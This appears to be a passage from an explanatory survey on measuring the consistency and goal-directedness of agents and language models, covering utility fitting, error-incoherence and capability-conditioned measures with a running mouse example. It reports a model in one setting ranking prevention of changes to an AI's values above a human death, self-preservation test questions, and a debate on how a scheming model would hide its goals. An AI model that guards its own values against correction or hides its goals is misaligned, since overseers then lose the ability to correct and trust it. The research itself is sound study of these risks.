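Few real choosers are perfectly consistent, so a useful test has to measure how inconsistent they are. The economist Sydney Afriat devised an efficiency index that measures this for purchases. If a buyer chose bundle x when bundle y was affordable, the choice counts as evidence that the buyer likes x at least as much as y. If y was cheaper, the choice counts as evidence that the buyer strictly prefers x. The purchases are inconsistent if these comparisons form a cycle that includes at least one strict preference.

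For example, a mouse has 12 lever presses a day to spend on cheese and seeds, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Price of cheese | Price of a seed | The mouse buys | Cost of the other day's food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 press | 2 presses | 2 cheese, 5 seeds | 9 presses |
| 2 | 2 presses | 1 press | 5 cheese, 2 seeds | 9 presses |

On each day the mouse could have bought the other day's food and had three presses left, so it seems to prefer each bundle to the other. To compute the index, the observer relaxes the test by a factor *e* between 0 and 1, and counts x as preferred to y only if y cost at most *e* times what the buyer spent. The index is the value of *e* below which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, so the mouse wasted up to a quarter of its budget. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

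Like the other measures, the index needs a baseline, because a score near 1 is impressive only if the buyer had many chances to be inconsistent. A mouse that spends a random share of its presses on cheese, and the rest on seeds, would contradict itself on these two days only one time in nine. If prices stayed the same and only the budget grew, a mouse that spent its whole budget each day could not be inconsistent.

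In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to OpenAI's GPT, using budget decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. GPT's choices were more consistent than those of human participants, but its score depended on how the researchers worded the task. The choices were between a few goods in a controlled setting, and the model had nothing at stake.

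### One value function for a whole policy

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a test for policies, which don't come with a list of purchases. It uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For an agent that cares only about some distant outcome, nothing is gained along the way, so the equation has no term for immediate reward:

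V_t(s) = max over actions of E[V_{t+1}(s′)].

The value of being in state *s* at time *t* is the expected value of the next state, given the best available action. The observer looks for values that satisfy this condition and make every action the policy takes optimal. If no such values exist, the policy doesn't serve any single distant goal.

Suppose a mouse always leaves the kitchen for the cellar and always leaves the cellar for the kitchen, though it could stay in either. At the last move before the outcome counts, the first habit requires the cellar to be worth more and the second requires the kitchen to be worth more, so no value function fits both. If the equation included a reward at every step, a value function could fit both habits, because the mouse might enjoy moving between rooms. Some value function would then fit any policy.

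The observer also has to exclude the value function that treats all states as equal, since it too fits every policy. The mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time then fails the test, unless the test allows for mistakes. In the same situation, it sometimes takes the cheese and sometimes leaves it, and both moves can be best only if cheese and no cheese are worth the same. The mouse that always runs away from cheese passes, although it never gets any, because its choices are consistent.

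A later suggestion in the same discussion moves towards a matter of degree. The observer marks off a region without rewards and treats the ways out of it as the possible goals. There are then three things to check:

1. Whether the system takes the shortest path to whichever exit it uses.
2. Whether, for each pair of exits, it always chooses one of them unless the other is closer by at least some fixed number of steps.
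3. Whether these pairwise choices put all the exits in a single order.

A few contradictions would lower the score, but not to zero. A mouse that uses different exits from different starting points could still score well. Like the eigenvalue measure, though, the test would penalise a courier who keeps making rounds.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind on language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, though an appendix lists 33 models that they used in most of the experiments.

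In the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, the default number of pairs for N outcomes is 2N log₂ N. For 500 outcomes, this is about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. An algorithm picks pairs that are likely to be informative, mainly those where the outcomes seem close in value or have had few comparisons so far. The model answers each question 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of roughly 180,000 answers.

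The researchers then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumes that the utility varies from one comparison to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the 80% mouse's two outcomes are cheese and no cheese, their average utilities differ by 0.84 standard deviations.

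The main score is the percentage of pairs held back from the fitting in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This tests the order of the model's preferences but not their strength. The 80% mouse usually chooses cheese, and cheese has the higher fitted utility, so the mouse would score 100%, the same as one that always chooses cheese.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
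|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Log probability of a preference cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

The random answers have a confidence above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. Accuracy rises with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes at random and found that cycles fall below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's logarithm corresponds to 2.5% if it is in base 10 and 20% if it is natural, so GPT-4o is above 1% either way.

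Other tests checked for further properties of an ideal agent. One compared a lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its possible results, which should be equal under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for instance for the results of an upcoming election. Another test used 20 scenarios in which one state makes a later one more likely. In larger models, the utilities of the earlier states were closer to what one would expect if those states mattered as means to the later ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities absurd, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

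To test whether models act on these utilities, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings carry over to other kinds of question, but the models were still only stating preferences and did not have to act on them.

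Among the results, exchange rates attracted the most attention. The researchers fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They conclude that language models have "value systems" in a meaningful sense.

### Wording, order and forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations.

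Even strong models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, so option order did matter. The researchers interpret this as indifference, which the format gives models no direct way to express. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Counting "always A" as a 50–50 split also improved the fit on held-back pairs. This evidence makes the interpretation convincing when the options are close in value. The method also treats the mouse that always goes left as indifferent to cheese, which seems right, but it doesn't distinguish that mouse from one that moves at random.

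Models that are often indifferent might choose a neutral answer when offered one. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its ratings produced a hierarchy of countries, as in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair. The study is not an exact replication of *Utility Engineering*, because it averaged ratings and did not fit exchange rates.

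Perhaps the model has no preference and the forced choice created one. Or perhaps it has learned that the proper answer is to value all lives equally, and the forced choice revealed a tendency that this answer hides. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the second reading, noting that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Consistency can't show which reading is right, because always answering "no preference" is also consistent and fits a utility function that gives every country the same value.

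### Small improvements and different tasks

Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid impact are usually easy to rank, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the same list, made a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. If it prefers B to the improved A, but still prefers the improved A to the original, its preferences form a cycle like the one in the fruit example.

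A ladder passes against a given alternative if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations and 100 ladders, 59.5% of ladder-alternative pairs passed. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could recognise an improvement. Their answers to individual questions were also usually decisive, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

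A model fails the test if its success rate dips even slightly at one of the seven versions, but a model that chose the alternative every time would pass, because its success rate would stay at zero. Passing models with flat success rates may have helped Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had the top score of 80.1% with reasoning switched on, although its choices changed little from the worst version to the best. By looser measures, the versions do affect the models' choices in the right direction. The results are therefore stronger evidence against models having a precise ranking than against their having any ranking at all.

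These results also weaken the link between scale and consistency. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The choices covered every pair of 50 outcomes, and the researchers fit a separate set of utilities for each setting.

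The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of outcomes shifted significantly in at least one pair of settings. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. The Reddit post and the setting with no task differed most from the rest, so the plain question that earlier studies relied on is itself an unusual context.

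For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This overstates the change somewhat, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The rates in two settings differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. Even so, anyone reporting a rate like "ten lives for one" should say what the model was doing when it answered.

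These results are compatible with a good utility fit in each setting, because a system can have one consistent set of preferences when writing essays and another when writing scripts. An observer could still fit a single utility function to both by including the task in the description of the outcome, but each added detail like this makes it easier to fit any behaviour at all.

### Does consistency lead to goals?

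Shah and Grace disagree about what consistency implies. Shah concludes from the trivial-utility problem that consistency alone can't imply the kind of goal-directedness that worries people about AI, because harmless behaviour can be consistent too.

Grace accepts that consistency doesn't rule out any behaviour but thinks it can still make some kinds more likely. She mainly argues that consistency depends on what a system actually prefers, and not only on whether an outsider can invent preferences that fit its choices. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. If the program really wants its user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has a reason to change by its own standards, because it is paying an extra dollar a week for classes the user can't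 attend. This is true even though an outsider could explain its choices by saying that it likes agreeing to things.

Grace describes three pressures on a system to become more consistent: it wants to stop losing things it values, its makers want it to work, and more consistent rivals compete with it. She expects the system to keep roughly the same values but waste less. For example, a system that values a red ball at between 10 and 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12, and is unlikely to start caring intensely about one exact sequence of trades. Because it no longer works against itself, it will push harder towards whatever it already favoured and look more goal-directed.

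The pressure to become consistent may be weak. AI Impacts, a research organisation where Grace works, lists what a system would need to respond to it. The system must detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for it to matter, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Humans have faced this pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate the independence condition in well-known experiments. Most language models can't rewrite their own weights once they are in use, so for them the pressure would have to come mainly from developers and competition.

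Shah is right that consistent behaviour alone isn't a sign of a goal. Grace predicts how systems with real preferences will develop. She would expect the rise in fit with scale in *Utility Engineering*, but not the GPT-5.4 results. The gains from reasoning might be a small example of the mechanism she describes, if reasoning lets a model detect a conflict between its preferences. All of this assumes that language models have preferences that could conflict.

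### Answers and effort

A model can rank outcomes consistently without wanting the ones it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model answer as various American politicians and fit utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. One model can evidently produce several different rankings on request, and it presumably doesn't pursue all of them. The ranking it gives when nobody assigns it a role may reflect what it does pursue, or it may come from another role, that of a helpful assistant. The researchers also found that the utilities of different models become more similar with scale, and suggest shared training data as the likely cause. A system that had only learned how people usually rank outcomes would also give consistent answers.

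Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first replicated the utility fit on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing this promise.

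| What the researchers compared | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models didn't produce better work even when it would supposedly save 1,000 lives than they did in a competition with nothing at stake. The other rows show that the judges could detect differences in quality and that the models could produce them. The last row also shows that the models didn't simply ignore the promised consequences, although the researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

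This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as incentives, but weaker evidence that they have no influence on behaviour. A person who would rather their employer gave to a cat shelter than a dog shelter might write an equally good report either way. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

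An earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that preferences did predict some behaviour. Models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their stated preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are choices between options, much like the choices used to fit the utilities. Doing a long task well for the sake of its result is closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal, but the fitted utilities have so far predicted very little about how well models do this.

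## Separating consistent errors from random ones

A model that fails at a long task may have been pursuing a different goal, or it may just have made mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times. They reason that a model with the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, so they treat failures that vary from run to run as a sign that it isn't pursuing a stable goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from this variation.

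The idea goes back to a blog post by one of the researchers. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the usual fears about misaligned AI assume a superintelligent system would be extremely coherent, whereas humans are intelligent and often incoherent. In a small survey for the post, four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions, five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is only evidence about the impressions of 11 people, and the coherence question combined how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour with how far the entity undermines itself. A company with dozens of unrelated projects, for example, may run them all well even though no single goal explains its behaviour.

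### Squared bias and variance

The measure is easiest to follow for software, where unit tests check whether a model's code works. Let y be 1 if the code passes a test in a given run and 0 if it fails, and let ȳ be the average over all runs. Then

error = average of (1 − y)²

squared bias = (1 − ȳ)²

variance = average of (y − ȳ)².

The error equals the squared bias plus the variance, and error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. The variance here comes from running one trained model repeatedly, whereas in statistics it usually comes from training a model several times.

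If the code passes a test in 60% of runs, the error is 0.40, the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, so the error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. If it passes in 90% of runs, the error is 0.10, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence rises to 0.9. For any success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p. On a single pass-fail test, a model that passes more often therefore looks less coherent.

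The same happens with the mouse, counting 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it.

| Mouse | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Towards it 20% of the time | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Always away from the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

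Error-incoherence ranks the random mouse as more coherent than the one that usually finds the cheese. MEG ranks them in the opposite order because it measures how well a goal predicts everything the mouse does, while error-incoherence describes only the mouse's failures.

### Pooling many questions

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. With pass-fail tests, the result is the probability that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the model retried the test. A model that passes nine tests every time and always fails the tenth has a success rate of 90% and a score of 0. A model that passes each of the ten tests in 90% of runs has the same success rate and a score of 0.9. With pooling, therefore, the success rate no longer determines the score, which also depends on whether failures are concentrated on particular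 tests.

A better model may then score higher or lower. Suppose a small model answers ten hard questions correctly 10% of the time, and a larger one 40% of the time. The score rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Now take ten easy questions, one of which has the wrong answer in the answer key. The small model gets the other nine right 80% of the time and the larger one 98% of the time, but both always "fail" the tenth. The score falls from 0.51 to 0.15, because the larger model has eliminated most of its slips and the consistent error remains. Neither model's goals need to differ for this to happen. (The decomposition that Hägele and colleagues use assumes that there are no wrong labels.)

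When a question has more than two possible answers, which wrong answers a model gives also matters. One version of the measure, based on the Brier score, treats an answer as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences from the row for the correct answer. On a question with four options, a model that is right in 40% of runs scores 0.4 on this measure if it gives the same wrong answer every time it is wrong, and 0.6 if its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options.

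The main multiple-choice results use a logarithmic version, in which the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the average prediction is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so that a model could express doubt without changing its answer between runs. This version is harsh when a model gives only a single answer. It replaces probabilities of zero with about 10⁻¹², so the geometric mean puts nearly all the weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears, and so the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time would score almost exactly 1. Hägele and colleagues report that the different versions gave qualitatively similar results.

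### Longer reasoning

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025.

| Benchmark | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, multiple choice | 30 per question, 3 with each of 10 sets of worked examples |
| MMLU | 5,700 general knowledge questions, multiple choice | The same |
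| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems | 30 per problem |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions about, for instance, self-preservation | 30 per question |

The researchers ran o3-mini 100 times on GPQA and resampled those runs to check that 30 were enough. The averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 runs, but the figures for single questions didn't necessarily stabilize by then.

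When questions were sorted by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and benchmark. Among the Qwen3 models, the level of error-incoherence on GPQA and how steeply it rose with length were almost the same at every size, although the larger models answered more questions correctly.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check this, the researchers split the runs for each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherent errors. A run in which the model wavers between answers will be longer and could end on any of them. Some questions may also have only one answer that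 a short argument can support but several that a long argument can, regardless of the model.

Results with larger reasoning budgets support this doubt. If length itself caused the inconsistency, more reasoning should have increased it, but error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often "Wait" appeared in its reasoning. They found no clear relation between this count and error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU higher counts went with higher error-incoherence.

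### Larger models

Real models showed opposite trends with size, like those in the invented example. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not follow it on the hardest questions.

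The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, called this selective because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three kinds of experiment showed a robust increase. But those two are the survey and an experiment with very small networks, so the evidence from actual language models is mixed.

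*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) appears to contradict the claim about size. It reports that when a model is wrong in repeated runs, it often gives the same wrong answer, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning. Both findings can be true. Suppose a small model is right 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three other options, while a larger one is right 60% of the time and always makes the same error. Under the Brier version, error-incoherence is 0.47 for the small model and 0.60 for the larger one. The larger model's errors are more consistent, but its score is higher because it is right more often. Looking at the wrong answers alone is a better way to tell whether they are consistent.

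Hägele and colleagues revised *The Hot Mess of AI* after the criticism. One of them conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract for the ICLR conference still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper defines "error-incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, parts of which were "sloppy". The researchers now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and add that the need for well-defined targets limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. The revised abstract keeps the paper's main inference, that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

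### A network that imitates an optimiser

The experiment with small networks comes closest to a direct comparison with an ideal agent. The researchers wrote an optimiser that steps towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. Then they let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and compared its final positions with the true minimum.

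As the networks grew larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM replied that a small network's bias reflects a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue another goal, so the result has little relevance to misaligned superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends like this one to predict the behaviour of such systems better than thought experiments do.

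The experiment's definition of variance is a further problem. The networks always chose their most likely output, so repeated runs from the same point would have been identical. The experiment therefore measures variance across starting points, which the researchers scattered around the minimum. If the points were spread evenly, the average final position of a network that never moved would be the minimum, so the network would have no bias and an error-incoherence of 1. By the paper's reasoning, this network would have the right objective. Low bias is good evidence of the right objective only if runs from different starting points also end closer together than they began.

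### Averaging several attempts

Combining several attempts reduces error-incoherence, as expected. The researchers sampled 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias stayed the same. For the unit test with a 60% pass rate, averaging 32 results would reduce the variance from 0.24 to 0.0075 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to less than 0.05.

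The same model can score as incoherent or highly coherent depending on how many of its attempts are combined, even though any goals it might have stay the same. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, since they can't undo an action and try again.

### From errors to goals

The examiner chooses the target in all these calculations. If cheese on the left and cheese on the right count as separate questions, a mouse that always goes left always passes one and always fails the other, and its score of 0 correctly suggests a consistent tendency. But a mouse that ignores the cheese and chases a beetle, which is equally likely to be on either side, gets the cheese half the time and scores 0.5, just like a mouse that moves at random. Unless the examiner records where the beetle is, they can't tell these two mice apart.

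A capable agent may reach the same goal by many routes. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* made the related point in 2023 that an agent can seem less coherent without being any less goal-directed, and might even be more goal-directed and less of a stimulus-response machine. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), even the most consistent of four models took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions on identical inputs. Such variation doesn't affect the SWE-bench measure, which compares which tests pass and ignores how the model wrote the code. It does matter for the open-ended safety questions, because the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. Two different explanations of the same decision could therefore count as variation. The researchers couldn't calculate a bias for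 these answers.

The safety questions are the part of the experiments most closely related to goals, but they provide little evidence. For the multiple-choice version, the appendix leaves out question sets without a noticeable trend. In one example, Sonnet 4 kept switching between two answers to a question about being disconnected, but the researchers chose this example because it had some of the highest variance in the dataset. A model that is indifferent between the two answers would also switch. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that randomness can even be the best strategy, since a good player of many games has to be unpredictable.

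Consistent errors don't have to come from a goal either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to an economics exam question reduced the share of answers with sound reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the models' answers stayed consistent across repeated rounds. The models were presumably trying to answer correctly and were misled in the same way each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, 52 of 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard question were marked wrong, but about 30% of those were correct answers that the scoring method failed to recognise, such as a name in a slightly different form.

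David Johnston, replying to RobertM, gave a reasonable defence of the measure. He argued that a highly capable system with the wrong objective would usually know the best way to achieve it and so would fail consistently. If it picked a new objective every day, it would keep undoing its own work. Mostly random errors in very capable models would therefore suggest that they are not competently pursuing the wrong goal. But Johnston calls the present results "extremely weak evidence" that such AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

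A scheming model, which hides its goals until it can act on them, is the hardest case. Sohl-Dickstein says that its failures would be mostly bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if the examiner measures the outcome the model's goal concerns. RobertM points out that in a science exam, behaving well may serve the same model's goal, and its few errors would then be ordinary mistakes. He also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high error-incoherence should be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position, since any unintended goal would probably differ between runs, unless training had directly rewarded a bad goal. The low bias is reassuring about the measured tasks, but it doesn't rule out a consistent goal that affects behaviour only in other situations.

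Sohl-Dickstein's exception about training is important. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what its makers wanted. They worry that the second part would dominate in very capable models with poorly specified objectives, because the other sources of error would shrink. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful problem of this kind, so their experiments provide little evidence about a model that has learned to pursue a badly chosen reward, which is where one would most expect consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

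## Comparing a system with the best use of its own abilities

A small network that misses its target may have the right goal but too little capacity to reach it. Any comparison with a perfect agent has the same ambiguity. The mouse's 80% record, for example, could come from a poor sense of smell or from a tendency to wander off. Arghal and colleagues met this problem when designing their grids. Language models, including leading ones, kept backtracking in grids they could only partly see, and it was hard to tell whether they lacked the skill or the goal. The researchers therefore showed their model the whole grid.

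### Why behaviour doesn't separate goals from shortcomings

More observation would not have settled the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes any mistakes the agent makes in pursuing its reward. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward function is.

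Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't work here, although it is the usual solution to this kind of problem and the one that Orseau and colleagues and Kosoy use. An observer can take any explanation (p, R) and reverse both the planner p and the reward function R. The reversed planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p and −R together produce the same policy as p and R. The mouse example, which caused trouble for the method of Orseau and colleagues, is a case of this. The mouse may want the cheese and take the better action 80% of the time, or want to avoid the cheese and take the worse action 80% of the time. These two descriptions are about equally long, so preferring the simpler one does little to decide between them.

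Three other explanations are also close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. In the first, the planner ignores the reward, and the reward is always zero. In the second, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does, which is the trivial utility function again. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is -1 for doing what the policy does. This closeness in simplicity assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make any chosen explanation short. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule these explanations out.

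Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these. To fit human behavior, for example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument is plausible, but the reversed explanation is a problem even if the argument is wrong, because an AI system that guessed wrongly between a person's goals and their opposite could do great harm while trying to help.

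People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these "normative assumptions" can't come from observation alone. The measures in earlier sections also rely on such assumptions. Kosoy's measure includes only goals that the policy serves well, and MEG is based on the assumption that mistakes are rarer when they do more harm to the goal.

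Knowing how an agent computes its choices can help an observer infer its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but an observer could tell them apart by checking whether her calculation uses the cards or Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what the parts of the calculation stand for.

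### A less demanding ideal

One possible assumption is that an agent does as well as its limits allow. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian develop this idea in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program that would eventually find the best chess move is of little use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best computation before every action doesn't solve the problem either, because that choice takes time as well. They propose bounded optimality, which asks whether an agent runs the best program available to it, given its computing resources, and not whether each action is the best one. Psychologists adopted the idea under the name of resource rationality, as *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recounts. In the version that *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) sets out, the ideal is the strategy,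 among those a given brain can carry out, with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used.

Suppose a single sniff identifies the correct side 80% of the time, and errors are independent between sniffs. Following the majority of three sniffs raises the mouse's accuracy to 89.6% and its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.79. But if each sniff reduces utility by 0.2, the mouse ends up with 0.4 after one sniff and 0.19 after three. The resource-rational mouse therefore sniffs once, even though it will be wrong 20% of the time.

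An observer who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behavior count as resource-rational. Even a mouse that never sniffs is resource-rational if the observer sets the cost of sniffing high enough. Armstrong and Mindermann mention resource rationality as a way to reinterpret human biases as sensible shortcuts, but they expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

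### Capability-conditioned goal-directedness

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply the less demanding ideal to language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure, GD, is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]).

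R is the total reward on a task, π is the model's policy, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. The maximum is over all policies π′ with the same relevant abilities as the model. GD is the fraction of the gap between random performance and the best performance its abilities allow that the model closes. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

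The mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, and a random mouse has 0. The goal-directedness (GD) score then depends on how well the mouse can smell.

| How often the nose is right | Best possible expected utility | GD of the 80% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The mouse wastes a good part of its ability if it can always smell where the cheese is, but it does everything it can and gets the top score if its nose is right only 80% of the time. A mouse that relies on its nose can't produce the result in the last row, so an observer who got 1.5 would have to test the nose again.

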